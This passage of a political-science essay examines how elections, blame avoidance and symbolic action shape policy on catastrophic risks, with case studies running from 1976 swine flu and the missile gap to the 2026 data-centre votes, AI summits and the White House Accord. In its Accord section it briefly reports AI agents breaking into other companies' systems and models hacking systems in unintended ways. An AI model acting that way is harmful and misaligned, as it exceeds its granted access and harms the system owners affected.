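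Governor Newsom's decisions on two child-safety bills give a little evidence about his motives. In October 2025 he signed SB 243, which requires operators of companion chatbots to have procedures for users who talk of suicide. On the same day he vetoed AB 1064, which would have kept many such chatbots away from minors. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, had sponsored AB 1064 and had withdrawn its support for SB 243 after legislators weakened it, so Newsom was not simply following the advocates. His decisions are consistent with accepting disclosure duties but resisting restrictions on products, whether because the industry matters to California's economy or because it matters to him politically. His stated reason for the veto was that AB 1064 might lead to a total ban on chatbots for minors, which is at least an argument about the bill's effects.

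### Delays in Britain and the European Union

Before it won the election of July 2024, the British Labour Party promised binding rules for the companies that make the most powerful AI models. The government repeatedly put off the bill, and its *Artificial intelligence update* of September 2026 still listed no frontier AI bill. Meanwhile, it published a plan for AI growth, joined the United States in refusing to sign the statement of the 2025 Paris AI summit, and renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, as Kraus describes. Ministers had reasons to delay at both of Putnam's levels. Abroad, they wanted a trade agreement with a US administration that treats foreign technology rules as barriers to American companies. At home, musicians, writers and their allies in the House of Lords were fighting the government over the use of copyrighted work to train AI, and any AI bill would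 have given them another chance to amend the law. Waiting was also defensible as policy because the British institute could already test leading models by agreement with their developers, and a law written in 2024 might soon have become outdated.

France had made a similar turn earlier, before Trump's return could have influenced it. In 2022 it proposed extending the EU's AI Act to general-purpose models, but in late 2023 it joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for them. Between those dates, the French start-up Mistral raised €105 million. Its co-founder Cédric O, a former minister and a founding member of President Macron's party, warned that the Act could kill the company. Kraus finds France's change of position easier to understand given this background. But a government that sincerely wanted a European competitor to American companies might have reached the same view without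 any personal connection.

The EU has since postponed another part of the Act, the duties on "high-risk" uses of AI such as hiring and credit scoring. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 moved them to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Governments had asked for a pause, and Sweden's prime minister had done so publicly in 2025. But the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were also late, which was a verifiable reason for delay apart from politics. The delay does not cover the Act's separate duties for general-purpose models, which are the ones aimed at catastrophic risk. The amending law also banned AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material, which may have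 made legislators who wanted stricter rules more willing to support the delay.

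## Elections, blame and what voters notice

Voters decide whether a politician keeps her job, but most of them know little about what she did to prevent disasters. Researchers have measured the consequences of this lack of knowledge in the case of floods, storms and fires, which happen often enough to study statistically.

### What voters reward

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, combined American presidential election results from 1988 to 2004 with records of federal spending in 3,141 counties. They divided the spending into relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, and preparedness, such as flood protection, firefighter training and earthquake planning. They compared each county with itself over time and removed any change that affected the whole country in a given election. The result therefore could not be explained by a county's consistent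 support for one party or by a national swing against the president.

Counties that received more disaster relief gave more votes to the president's party. On average, preparedness spending in the three years before an election had no effect on the vote. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar of preparedness spending prevented more than $7 of damage within one election cycle and about $15 in total.

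They offered several possible explanations. Relief mostly goes to individuals, while preparedness protects everyone in an area. Journalists cover rescues more than drainage works. The benefits of preparedness also tend to come late and be invisible, as with the $2 billion programme in the worked example. Voters may also care more about the present. The study measured votes rather than reasons, so it can't rank these explanations, but the $7 figure counts against impatience as the main one, because nearly half of the benefit arrived before the next election and voters still did not reward it.

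The $15 estimate is less secure than the finding about votes. Counties often get preparedness money after a bad flood, and the years after a bad flood are usually milder. Unless the statistical controls fully remove this pattern, the money will seem to have prevented damage that would not have happened anyway. The estimate also comes from familiar hazards, for which engineers know what works, so it is weak evidence about the return on preparing for an engineered virus.

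Later studies found voters more attentive, mainly to what officials do after a disaster. Gasper and Reeves (2011) examined elections for governor and president from 1970 to 2006. Voters punished governors and presidents for severe weather damage, but they responded far more to what those officials did. When a president refused a governor's request for federal aid, the president lost votes and the governor gained them. *Retrospection, Fairness, and Economic Shocks* (Bechtel and Mannino, 2022) reports a survey experiment in which Americans judged relief by their ideas of fairness, which suggests that they do more than reward whoever sends money.

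Healy and Malhotra (2010), in *Random Events, Economic Losses, and Retrospective Voting*, found that the president's party loses votes when tornadoes cause economic damage. *Learning about voter rationality*, a theoretical paper in the *American Journal of Political Science*, shows that rational voters may also change their votes after an event no president controls, because it gives them a chance to learn about the incumbent. A storm tests how well officials prepared, but voters have no such test for a catastrophe that has never happened.

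### Blame and the swine flu vaccine

Politicians who can't earn credit for prevention may still fear blame. In *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986), the political scientist Kent Weaver argued that politicians care more about escaping blame for unpopular acts than about claiming credit for popular ones, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains. He described eight ways of avoiding blame, including keeping an awkward question off the agenda, passing the decision to someone else, finding a scapegoat, and joining whichever side proves popular.

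Blame avoidance usually favours doing nothing about a rare danger, because few people blame a minister for a disaster nobody expected. A written warning from a senior official changes this, as it did in the United States in 1976.

In February 1976 a soldier died of influenza at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. He had caught a type of virus common in pigs, and many scientists believed that a similar virus had caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed about half a million Americans. Blood tests suggested that the virus had infected more than 200 soldiers, but nobody found it spreading outside the base. In March David Sencer, the director of the Center for Disease Control, recommended vaccinating the whole country before winter. In his memo he called a pandemic a strong possibility but gave no probability. Experts privately put the chance at 2% to 20%, according to *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978),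 a study that Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg wrote for the next administration's health secretary.

The warning lost its uncertainty on the way to the president. Within days David Mathews, the health secretary, told the White House budget director that projections showed the virus killing a million Americans in 1976. The choice before President Gerald Ford, who was running for election that year, then looked like this:

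| | A pandemic comes | No pandemic comes |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccinate everyone | Credit for saving lives | Complaints about waste and side effects |
| Wait | Blame for ignoring a written warning | Hardly anyone notices |

Even by the highest private estimate, there was an 80% chance of no pandemic. But an official who wants to avoid blame focuses on the worst possible outcome, which in this case was a pandemic after the government had chosen to wait. Mathews later told Neustadt and Fineberg that "you can't face the electorate later" and explain that the chance was only 2% or 5%. Another official feared that Sencer's memo would leak if the administration rejected it.

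Ford announced the swine flu vaccination programme on 24 March, a day after losing the North Carolina primary to Ronald Reagan, but Neustadt and Fineberg did not conclude that he was looking for votes. Insurers refused to cover the vaccine manufacturers, and the plan stalled in Congress until August, when a deadly pneumonia broke out among people who had attended a veterans' convention in Philadelphia. Tests soon ruled out swine flu, but Congress still agreed within days to make the federal government responsible for claims.

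Vaccination began on 1 October and reached about 45 million people. In December the government stopped it after doctors reported cases of Guillain–Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis from which most patients recover. Researchers later estimated about one extra case for every 100,000 vaccinations, or roughly 450 in all. The pandemic never came, and the new administration dismissed Sencer.

Neustadt and Fineberg criticised the experts for being too confident in a theory based on little evidence. They also thought the government had decided more in March than it needed to. It had to order the vaccine then, because production takes months, but it could have waited until the autumn to decide whether to vaccinate people, and settled in advance what evidence would justify doing so.

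A rough calculation supports the second criticism better than the first. Suppose there was a 2% chance of a pandemic that would kill 100,000 people, that vaccinating everyone beforehand would prevent half of those deaths, and that storing the vaccine until cases appeared would prevent a quarter. Vaccinating at once would save an expected 1,000 lives, and storing the vaccine would save 500. If the vaccine paralyses one person in 100,000 and one in twenty of those dies, vaccinating 200 million people would kill about 100. Vaccinating at once is still clearly better, even at the experts' lowest estimate. Storing becomes better only when the chance of a pandemic falls below 0.4%. After the southern hemisphere's winter passed without an outbreak, the chance may well have fallen that far, but the government had no plan for changing course.

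So policy analysis could have led to the same decision in March as fear of blame did. In 2006 Sencer and a former colleague, Donald Millar, defended the programme by arguing that it is better to overreact than to do too little when lives are at stake. The fear of blame is clearer in what officials did next. They had justified the programme by citing the prospect of a million deaths, and would have had to answer for it if they stopped.

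### The missile gap

An opponent can also expose a government to blame by claiming that it has missed a danger. In 1958 the newspaper columnist Joseph Alsop predicted that by 1961 the Soviet Union would have 1,000 intercontinental missiles and the United States 70. John F. Kennedy, then a senator preparing to run for president, took up this "missile gap" in a speech that August and blamed President Eisenhower for putting the budget ahead of defence. He and other Democrats repeated the charge through the 1960 campaign.

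Kennedy had some basis for warning about Soviet missiles, because American intelligence agencies had also forecast hundreds of them within a few years and Khrushchev boasted of mass production. Eisenhower had reason to doubt these claims because U-2 planes had found no large deployment. But their photographs covered only part of the country, and he could not publish them without admitting to the flights. He therefore had to ask voters to trust him, while his critics could cite alarming numbers without risk to themselves.

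In February 1961, less than three weeks after the inauguration, Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters that there was no missile gap. The White House replied that its review was unfinished. In March Kennedy asked Congress for more missile submarines and more capacity to build Minuteman missiles. By September satellite photographs had brought the official estimate of Soviet launchers down to between 10 and 25. The true number of operational launchers was about four, and the United States already had several dozen. Kennedy kept expanding the force, and the United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles, about twice as many as Eisenhower's last budget had provided for.

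McNamara said in 1967 that the United States would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans. But better information arrived in 1961, and the expansion continued. Kennedy had campaigned on the claim that American defences were weak, and he could hardly cut the programme in his first year. Air force generals were also asking for far more than 1,000 missiles, so the campaign was probably only one of the causes.

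Writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl (2022) used the missile gap and the wartime effort to build an atomic bomb before Germany to warn policymakers about claims of new arms races, including in AI. In both cases the United States was racing a rival that was hardly racing; Germany had largely abandoned its attempt by 1942. They advise finding out whether a rival is racing before speeding up, since speeding up may start the race. This is sensible, but two false alarms do not show that most alarms are false. After signing the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, the Soviet Union secretly built a huge programme to make them, and Western governments underestimated it for years. Better intelligence would have helped in all three cases, but general disbelief would not have helped in the Soviet biological weapons case.

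### Data centres on the ballot

Voters can see the data centres where companies train and run AI models, though not the danger a model might pose. AP's *Voters’ Anger at High Electricity Bills and Data Centers* (2025) describes how electricity costs mattered in the elections of November 2025, when Georgia's voters removed two Republicans from the commission that regulates utilities. By the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, data centres had become a national campaign issue.

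That day voters in ten states decided 41 local contests over data centres, and opponents of development won 40. Voters passed 27 measures against data centres and rejected 13 proposals to help developers, according to Mills's *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (2026). Opponents lost only in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters turned down a review requirement. Margins were often very wide. In Ohio, Sunbury passed a ban on large facilities with 79% of the vote and Perry approved restrictions with 87%, according to WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026).

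Many of the measures were weaker than the bans and halts to construction described in Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026). The most common type capped a facility's electricity demand, typically at 25 megawatts, and others lasted only for a set period such as 180 days, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). A 25-megawatt cap still excludes any large AI campus. The Arizona Daily Star's *Democratic victories put billions in AI data center projects at risk* equates 13 gigawatts with the needs of 10 million homes, and at that rate 25 megawatts would supply about 19,000 homes.

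The result of 40 out of 41 also overstates how united the country is. More than half of the measures began as citizens' petitions, which people organise where they are already angry, and 21 of the successful ones were in Ohio, as the Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) points out. But national surveys also found strong opposition. In NBC's exit poll, 76% of voters said they would oppose a new data centre in their community.

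Americans who oppose data centres in their communities give mostly local reasons. The Conversation (2026) published an August survey of 1,000 American adults, 65% of whom opposed such centres. Asked why in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% the cost of utilities. Another 13% said they distrusted AI or its developers, and one of them wanted AI "proven safe" before companies deployed it on a large scale.

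### Two polls that seem to disagree

In the NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called data centres "crucial" (23%) or a "major" factor (33%) in their vote for Congress, according to Nazzaro and Frazin in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. Cygnal, a Republican polling firm, found that AI came last among the issues that drove people's votes, at 1%.

Both results can be right. In the exit poll, voters rated the issue by itself and could call as many issues crucial as they liked. Siewert reports in *Republicans were punished in the midterms for Trump's economic policies* that some 90% of voters in the AP Voter Poll, a survey of about 100,000, called the cost of living crucial or major. Cygnal's 1% comes from a ranking of issues against one another. If 100 voters all called both prices and data centres crucial but cared more about prices, data centres would score 100% when rated alone and 0% as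 the top issue. A voter who worried that a data centre would raise her electricity bill might also have chosen the cost of living in Cygnal's poll.

Neither figure shows how many people would have voted differently if the candidate had taken the other side, which is what a politician needs to know. *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (CBS News, 2026) reports that most Republicans opposed having a data centre nearby but still voted mainly for Republican candidates. Many of them could honestly have called the issue a major factor and still voted Republican. A better test would randomly assign voters to read about candidates who differ only in their position on data centres, and then compare the voters' choices.

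### Did voters punish the industry's friends?

The day after the election, Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reported that the lawmakers keenest on AI were the most likely to lose their seats. Newsweek had scored every member of Congress from sceptic to "booster", and 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by then were boosters. Its Senate figure is unclear. The article identifies two of the five defeated Republicans as boosters but gives the share as 60%, apparently by counting a third who had received a lot of money from the industry.

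The House figure means little without a base rate, the share of boosters among all the Republicans who might have lost. Suppose 60 House Republicans held vulnerable seats and 52 of them were boosters. If voters paid no attention to AI and removed 15 of the 60 for other reasons, about 13 of the losers would still be boosters. If only half of the 60 were boosters, chance alone would produce 13 or more boosters among the 15 losers less than once in 200 elections. Newsweek did not publish the share of boosters among vulnerable Republicans. It did find that Republicans in Congress were far more favourable to data centres than Democrats, so many of the losers were bound to be boosters in a year when Republicans lost heavily.

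Voters also had strong reasons to vote against Republicans that had nothing to do with AI. Boak, Yoo and Lodhi (2026) report in *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* that consumer prices had risen 3.7% in a year, the president had started an unpopular war with Iran, and more than half of voters called government corruption crucial to their vote. Data centres are hard to separate from these grievances because Democratic candidates deliberately linked them. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown beat Senator Jon Husted after attacking him over tax breaks for data centres while household bills rose.

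The August survey in The Conversation is better evidence. People who opposed data centres were more likely to favour Democratic candidates, even after the researchers accounted for party, ideology and demographic characteristics. But Trump was loudly in favour of data centres and many Democrats were against them, so some respondents may have chosen a candidate first and then taken their view from the campaign, which a single survey can't rule out.

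The clearest case of punishment comes from Piqua, Ohio, where three city commissioners, including the mayor, approved a data centre for Meta in November 2025. A year later, voters banned data centres by two to one and recalled all three commissioners in the same election, according to WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities*. A recall removes named officials without pitting them against a rival party, so the national mood explains much less of the result.

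### Money and the defeat of Alex Bores

Two networks of political committees fought over AI regulation during the 2026 election campaign. Leading the Future, the technology investors' network, wants light federal rules. Public First wants stricter ones. Its fundraising arm had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026).

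Public First says it spent more than $63 million, and Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026). Public First backed 17 congressional candidates and 10 won, while Leading the Future backed 48 and 41 won. Leading the Future's record is weak evidence of influence because it supported many candidates in safe seats. CNBC counted about $78.5 million in spending by AI groups in federal filings up to 20 October, 74% of it in primaries, according to UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*. Money probably has more effect in primaries because few people vote in them and the candidates often agree on most things.

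Their biggest contest was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district. Alex Bores, a state legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act, New York's transparency law for frontier AI developers, ran on AI safety. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against him, and groups supporting him spent about $15 million or more. He lost to Micah Lasher, 39% to 35%.

Bores's defeat does not show that supporting AI regulation loses elections. Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics* describes him as the underdog from the start. The retiring congressman and the governor endorsed Lasher, who also had at least $10 million from Michael Bloomberg, more than Leading the Future spent. Some observers thought the attacks had mainly made Bores better known. In his victory speech, Lasher promised to take no instructions from either group of AI donors.

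Leading the Future may have cared less about this seat than about the other politicians watching. In 2024 Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's political committee, spent more than $40 million against Sherrod Brown and helped defeat him, and many legislators took this as a warning. Such a threat works only while politicians believe it, and by the end of the autumn they had reasons to doubt it. Brown returned to the Senate. In South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points, Senator Darline Graham lost despite millions of dollars from committees close to Leading the Future. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) note in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* that both AI networks had largely stopped directly supporting candidates in most general elections.

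### Governor Abbott changes course

Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, called his state the epicentre of AI development in November 2025. By July 2026 he was talking about "pushing back" against data centres in residential areas, according to Texas Public Radio's *Texas Democrats promised to rein in data centers* (2026). On 3 August he stopped new ones from connecting to the state's electric grid and ordered an audit of their effects on power, the environment and tax revenue. He later suspended air permits for them.

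Abbott's Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, said that he was trying to protect his chances of re-election. The timing supports her claim, as does an October survey in which 79% of likely Texas voters wanted limits on the number of data centres. But Abbott also had a reason that didn't depend on the election. CNA's *Texas data centers face uncertain future after Hinojosa wins governor’s race* reports that developers had asked to connect more than 400 gigawatts of data centres, roughly what the entire American South would need. No grid operator could approve requests on that scale without finding out which projects were real.

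The details of Abbott's policy are more informative than its date. Several of the restrictions were temporary, and the audit was due to finish at the end of the year. The advocacy group Public Citizen found that the state was still issuing some permits after the announced halt, and Texas then shut down the automatic system responsible. Abbott also refused to call a special session of the legislature to put his conditions into law. La Nación's *Hinojosa vs. Abbott* reports his argument that regulators lacked the necessary information because fewer than 10% of the companies they asked had replied. This is a fair reason to delay a permanent law, but a governor who wanted to satisfy voters without losing developers might have done the same.

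Hinojosa beat Abbott, whose change of course may have come too late to convince anyone, or may have narrowed his defeat. Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, also became more sceptical of data centres before the election, and he won. Two governors are far too few to show whether changing position helps, particularly when each result matched the national swing.

### From electricity bills to catastrophic risk

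Voters can see the grievances behind the vote and trace them to specific officials, which they can rarely do with the benefits of disaster preparedness. A household sees its electricity bill every month, can blame a particular building for it, and knows which officials approved the project. Voters who ignored preparedness spending that prevented $15 of damage per dollar will notice when their electricity bill doubles.

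This pressure has so far produced measures on power, water and land. Hinojosa promised a moratorium on new data centres, an end to tax breaks and a local say over where companies build. In Washington, Husted's unsuccessful Ratepayer Protection Act would have kept the cost of grid upgrades off household bills. None of these measures limits what models a developer can train, or requires it to test them for dangerous abilities or report accidents.

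Limits on construction could still reduce risk indirectly if they made computing power scarce enough to slow the development of the most capable models. Local limits are poorly suited to this. In Ohio, projects already permitted or under construction will largely go ahead, and developers can move new ones to another county or country. Soon after the election, Google announced a $15 billion expansion of its data centres in Malaysia. A national or international limit would be harder to escape, but people who vote against a local data centre because of noise do not necessarily support one.

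Elections may have more effect through the people they bring to office. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's AI safety law, and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law, both won seats in the House with help from Public First. They will bring proposals on AI and join colleagues who, after this election, have less to fear from the industry's donors. Several of those colleagues have other priorities, though. Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the progressive caucus, spoke after the election of protecting "jobs, freedom, and lives from AI billionaires", an aim that could fit almost any bill.

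Many voters would apparently accept stronger measures. In a CNBC survey, 52% of registered voters thought companies should pause the development of advanced AI until Congress passes rules, and 32% thought they should continue. But the survey doesn't show how many people would vote against a legislator who let development continue. For now, a member of Congress can more easily win credit from these voters by lowering their electricity bills than by requiring safety tests that few of them would hear about.

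## Symbolic action and signalling

A symbolic policy mainly shows concern or allegiance, with little obligation, money or enforcement behind it. Voters who never hear about a safety test may well hear about a summit, so a government under pressure to act on a danger has reason to hold one. Some symbolic acts are empty, some give observers accurate information about the people who perform them, and a few later become law.

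### Reassurance and position taking

The American political scientist Murray Edelman made the classic argument about symbolic policies in *The Symbolic Uses of Politics* (1964). He observed that many regulatory laws did little to restrain the industries they targeted, yet the people who had demanded the laws stopped complaining. He argued that this happens because a law has two audiences. An industry wants something specific, such as a licence or a price, and employs lawyers who read every rule. The public is worried but unorganised, and rarely checks what happens after a law passes. The industry can therefore get what it wants from a law that only reassures the public. In antitrust, one of Edelman's examples, American politicians denounced monopolies for decades and passed laws against them, while large companies kept growing.

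Reassurance can leave people worse protected by reducing demand for stronger measures. Suppose 60% of voters want action on dangerous viruses, and an unfunded national strategy satisfies half of them. A party that then proposes laboratory inspections has the support of 30% of voters and will probably fail. A lack of public complaint is weak evidence for this theory, however, since people may also have stopped complaining because the law worked.

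In *Congress: The Electoral Connection* (1974), David Mayhew assumed that members of Congress want above all to be re-elected, and asked how they would then spend their time. Part of his answer was "position taking", or publicly stating a view that voters like through a speech, a vote or a bill. A single member can seldom show that she brought about a national policy, but she can always show that she voted for it. Mayhew observed that members get into trouble for voting on the wrong side, but hardly ever for being on the losing side. A legislator who sponsors a ban on risky virus research therefore gains about as much if it fails as if it passes. Though she may sincerely support the ban, she has little reason to spend months on the amendments that would get it through. The Senate's 99–1 vote against preemption in 2025 was partly position taking, because the outcome was already settled and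 senators could affect only their public image.

### Costly signals

Politicians and companies also make gestures that carry information. James Fearon, in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), asked how a government can convince a rival that it is willing to fight, when a bluffing government would say the same thing. It has to accept a loss, or the risk of one, that a bluffer would not. It can take the loss up front, for example by moving an army to the border, which Fearon calls sinking costs. Or it can arrange to suffer a loss only if it backs down, which he calls tying hands. A president does this by making a public promise that voters will punish him for breaking. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, although this makes war more likely because it is harder to retreat.

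The same logic applies to a company that wants people to think its AI models are safe. Suppose that reputation is worth $100 million. Signing a pledge costs nothing, so careful and careless companies both sign, and customers learn nothing from the signatures. Suppose instead that a company can pay $20 million for an outside audit, and the auditor publishes the results. A careful company gains $80 million. A careless one would pay for the audit and lose another $150 million in business after a bad report, for a total loss of $170 million, so it will not hire the auditor. Customers can then tell the companies apart by whether they hired an auditor. If the auditor keeps its findings private, both companies gain $80 million by hiring it, and the audit is no more informative than the pledge.

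### Why states build nuclear weapons

Symbolism may also influence decisions that cost billions. In *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?* (1996), the political scientist Scott Sagan compared three explanations. Under the security model, a state builds the bomb to counter a military threat it cannot meet in another way. Under the domestic politics model, scientists, officers or politicians want the bomb for their own purposes and persuade the government that the country needs it. Under the norms model, leaders build or renounce the bomb because the choice symbolizes the kind of country they lead.

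India fits the security model less well than one might expect. China defeated India in a border war in 1962 and tested a nuclear weapon in 1964, but India did not test a nuclear device until May 1974, and it waited another 24 years to test again. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi made the 1974 decision with a few scientists and advisers and little involvement from the armed forces. Her government was struggling with inflation and a national railway strike, and the test briefly made her more popular. Sagan concluded that domestic politics explained the timing better than the threat from China did.

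South Africa built six nuclear bombs and then dismantled them, a decision usually explained by the disappearance of the threat, because Cuba agreed in December 1988 to withdraw its troops from Angola and the Cold War was ending. Sagan noted that the programme had begun among scientists who wanted nuclear explosives for mining, and that the white government had a reason to destroy the weapons before a black majority government could inherit them.

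Sagan used France and Ukraine to support his norms model. West Germany faced the same Soviet army as France and relied on American protection, but France built its own bomb, which President de Gaulle regarded as a mark of a great power. He wrote "Hurrah for France!" after the first test, in February 1960. Ukraine inherited about 1,900 strategic warheads when the Soviet Union broke up and had good reason to fear Russia, but it gave them all up by 1996. Sagan argued that the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty had changed what the bomb stood for, so that keeping it would have associated Ukraine with North Korea rather than with the great powers, as it had France.

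Each case also has a plausible security explanation. India had no nuclear ally and needed years to master the technology. France could doubt that an American president would risk an attack on New York to defend Paris, especially after Washington had forced it to retreat from Suez in 1956. Ukraine did not control the launch codes, and keeping the warheads might have provoked Russia and led Western governments to withhold aid. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro built a general theory from such points in *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation* (2014). A state without a powerful ally gets the bomb only if it is too strong for its enemies to stop it by force without heavy losses, and a state with such an ally builds the bomb only if the ally leaves some important security needs unmet.

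The strongest argument on this side compares the countries that built nuclear weapons with those that never did. Ambitious scientists and leaders who want prestige exist everywhere, but only ten countries have built nuclear weapons, and all of them could point to a serious enemy. A threat therefore seems close to necessary, though it is clearly not sufficient, since South Korea and many others have lived beside a dangerous enemy without building a bomb. Sagan's other two models may help explain which threatened states went ahead, and when. Sagan also complained that historians tend to start from the bomb and work back to a threat that would justify it, a habit Allison had criticised in accounts of the missile crisis.

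### Four tests of a measure

The motives behind a measure are hard to establish, but its content can be checked. Four questions help to show whether it is mainly symbolic: whether it obliges anyone to act on the danger, whether anyone has provided money or staff for it, whether outsiders can find out if people are complying, and what happens to those who are not.

The table applies them to four measures on AI. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration at the first AI summit, held in Britain in November 2023. President Trump and executives of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models. The heaviest of these duties fall on developers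 whose models pose "systemic risk".

| Measure | Binding duty | Money | Monitoring | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | None | None | None | None |
| White House Accord | None | None from the government | Auditors whom each company chooses | None |
| RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents within 72 hours | A new office in the state's financial regulator | Incident reports to that office | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
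| EU powers over general-purpose models | Assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents | Staff of the Commission's AI Office | The Commission can demand documents and test models itself | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The maximum fines under the two laws differ more than the table suggests. For a company with a turnover of $100 billion, the largest EU fine would be $3 billion, while the largest New York fine for a first violation would be $1 million, or 0.001% of turnover. The company might treat the New York fine as a routine business expense, but it would still have to explain a lawsuit to its customers and investors.

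Passing the tests does not make a measure effective. The antitrust laws that Edelman considered symbolic also had duties and penalties, but they were not steadily enforced. A measure can also be useful even if it fails all four tests. The Bletchley Declaration acknowledged that AI could cause "catastrophic" harm, and by signing it, the United States and China at least showed that neither government dismissed the danger in public.

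### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Governments have held four summits in the series that began at Bletchley, and the names changed with the agenda. Britain called the first the AI Safety Summit. In Seoul, in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks for handling severe risks. France called the February 2025 meeting in Paris the AI Action Summit, and the American vice president, JD Vance, told the audience there that he had not come to talk about AI safety. India called the February 2026 meeting in New Delhi the AI Impact Summit. Whittlestone, in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested*, describes the Bletchley and Paris summits as "ostensibly the same series of events" with a radically different focus.

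Kraus points out that France had begun planning its summit well before the American election, which counts against explaining the change by Trump's return to office. The French government wanted investment, and the summit ended with investment announcements worth more than €100 billion. India chose "people, planet and progress" as its themes and gave "safe and trusted AI" one of seven working groups. It had its own reason to widen the agenda, because countries that don't develop frontier models gain little from discussing how to restrain them but a good deal from discussing access to computing power.

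Dozens of countries signed the statement in Paris, so a signature was weak evidence of a government's views. The American and British refusals were more informative because both governments lost some goodwill by refusing. Their stated reasons differed. Vance objected to excessive regulation, while the British government complained that the text was too vague about global governance and did not deal properly with national security, which is closer to saying it was too weak. In New Delhi the United States joined dozens of other countries, including China, in endorsing a voluntary declaration. This suggests that the later text required nothing the administration objected to, rather than that the administration's views had changed.

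The language of other meetings moved in the same direction. Kraus found that the G7's 2025 statement on AI does not contain the word "safety", whereas its 2023 code of conduct had recommended testing models for biological threats. Yet binding rules became stricter over the same period. The EU's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and California passed SB 53 a month later. Anyone who judged AI policy by the summits alone would have missed this and concluded that governments were losing interest in the danger.

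### The White House Accord

The one-page Accord followed a summer in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other companies' systems. Each company promises internal controls on its models, with a team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor to assess them and a board committee to oversee the process. The controls should cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack into systems in unintended ways. The government appoints no common auditor and prescribes no testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The chief executives of Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

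Trump called the document "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as a formal version of industry self-regulation, which Washington adopted as its response to the safety failures. Those present disagreed about how much it had settled. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks credited the president with getting companies to accept responsibility. Edelman's theory suggests that Sacks's reading is a concern, because a public that thinks the matter is settled will not ask for a law. According to The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*, however, the document says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

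The signature was a weak signal because rivals signed together, so none of them stood out, and because the Accord does not require auditors to publish what they find. The signature therefore resembles the private audit in the worked example, from which customers learn almost nothing. They would learn much more from a company that published its auditor's full report.

The promises became easier to check on 3 December, when officials met the six companies and set dates. The companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They said only that they would "aim to" have the board committees meet by the end of January. The auditors may therefore start work a month before the standards exist. The companies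 will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and they stressed the need to develop standards for auditing the controls, as Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* reports. The dates are a weak form of tying one's hands, because journalists can ask each company at the deadline who its auditor is, and a company with no answer will be embarrassed.

The administration announced its remedy before it asked for an analysis of the danger. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reports that the task force on AI adopted its charter on 15 October, with 120 days to finish its work. It commissioned a report from the president's scientific advisers on the risks to cybersecurity and biosecurity and on the control of models. If the task force keeps to its schedule, it will finish in mid-February, two weeks after the last of the companies' deadlines. This order is common after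 a scare, and an official might defend it by arguing that internal controls and auditors would be sensible under almost any estimate of the risk.

There is little sign that the Accord calmed the public, since voters turned against data centres five weeks later. But they objected mostly for local reasons that the Accord does not address, so this is only a weak test of Edelman's claim.

### "Super Intelligence"

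On the day of the Accord, Trump also ordered federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* prints the order in full. The order tells agencies not to "acknowledge" the old term where they can avoid it, but leaves existing regulations and contracts alone. It gives Trump's science adviser 60 days to propose a new legal definition. Until then, the new term covers exactly what federal law already calls artificial intelligence, which includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set.

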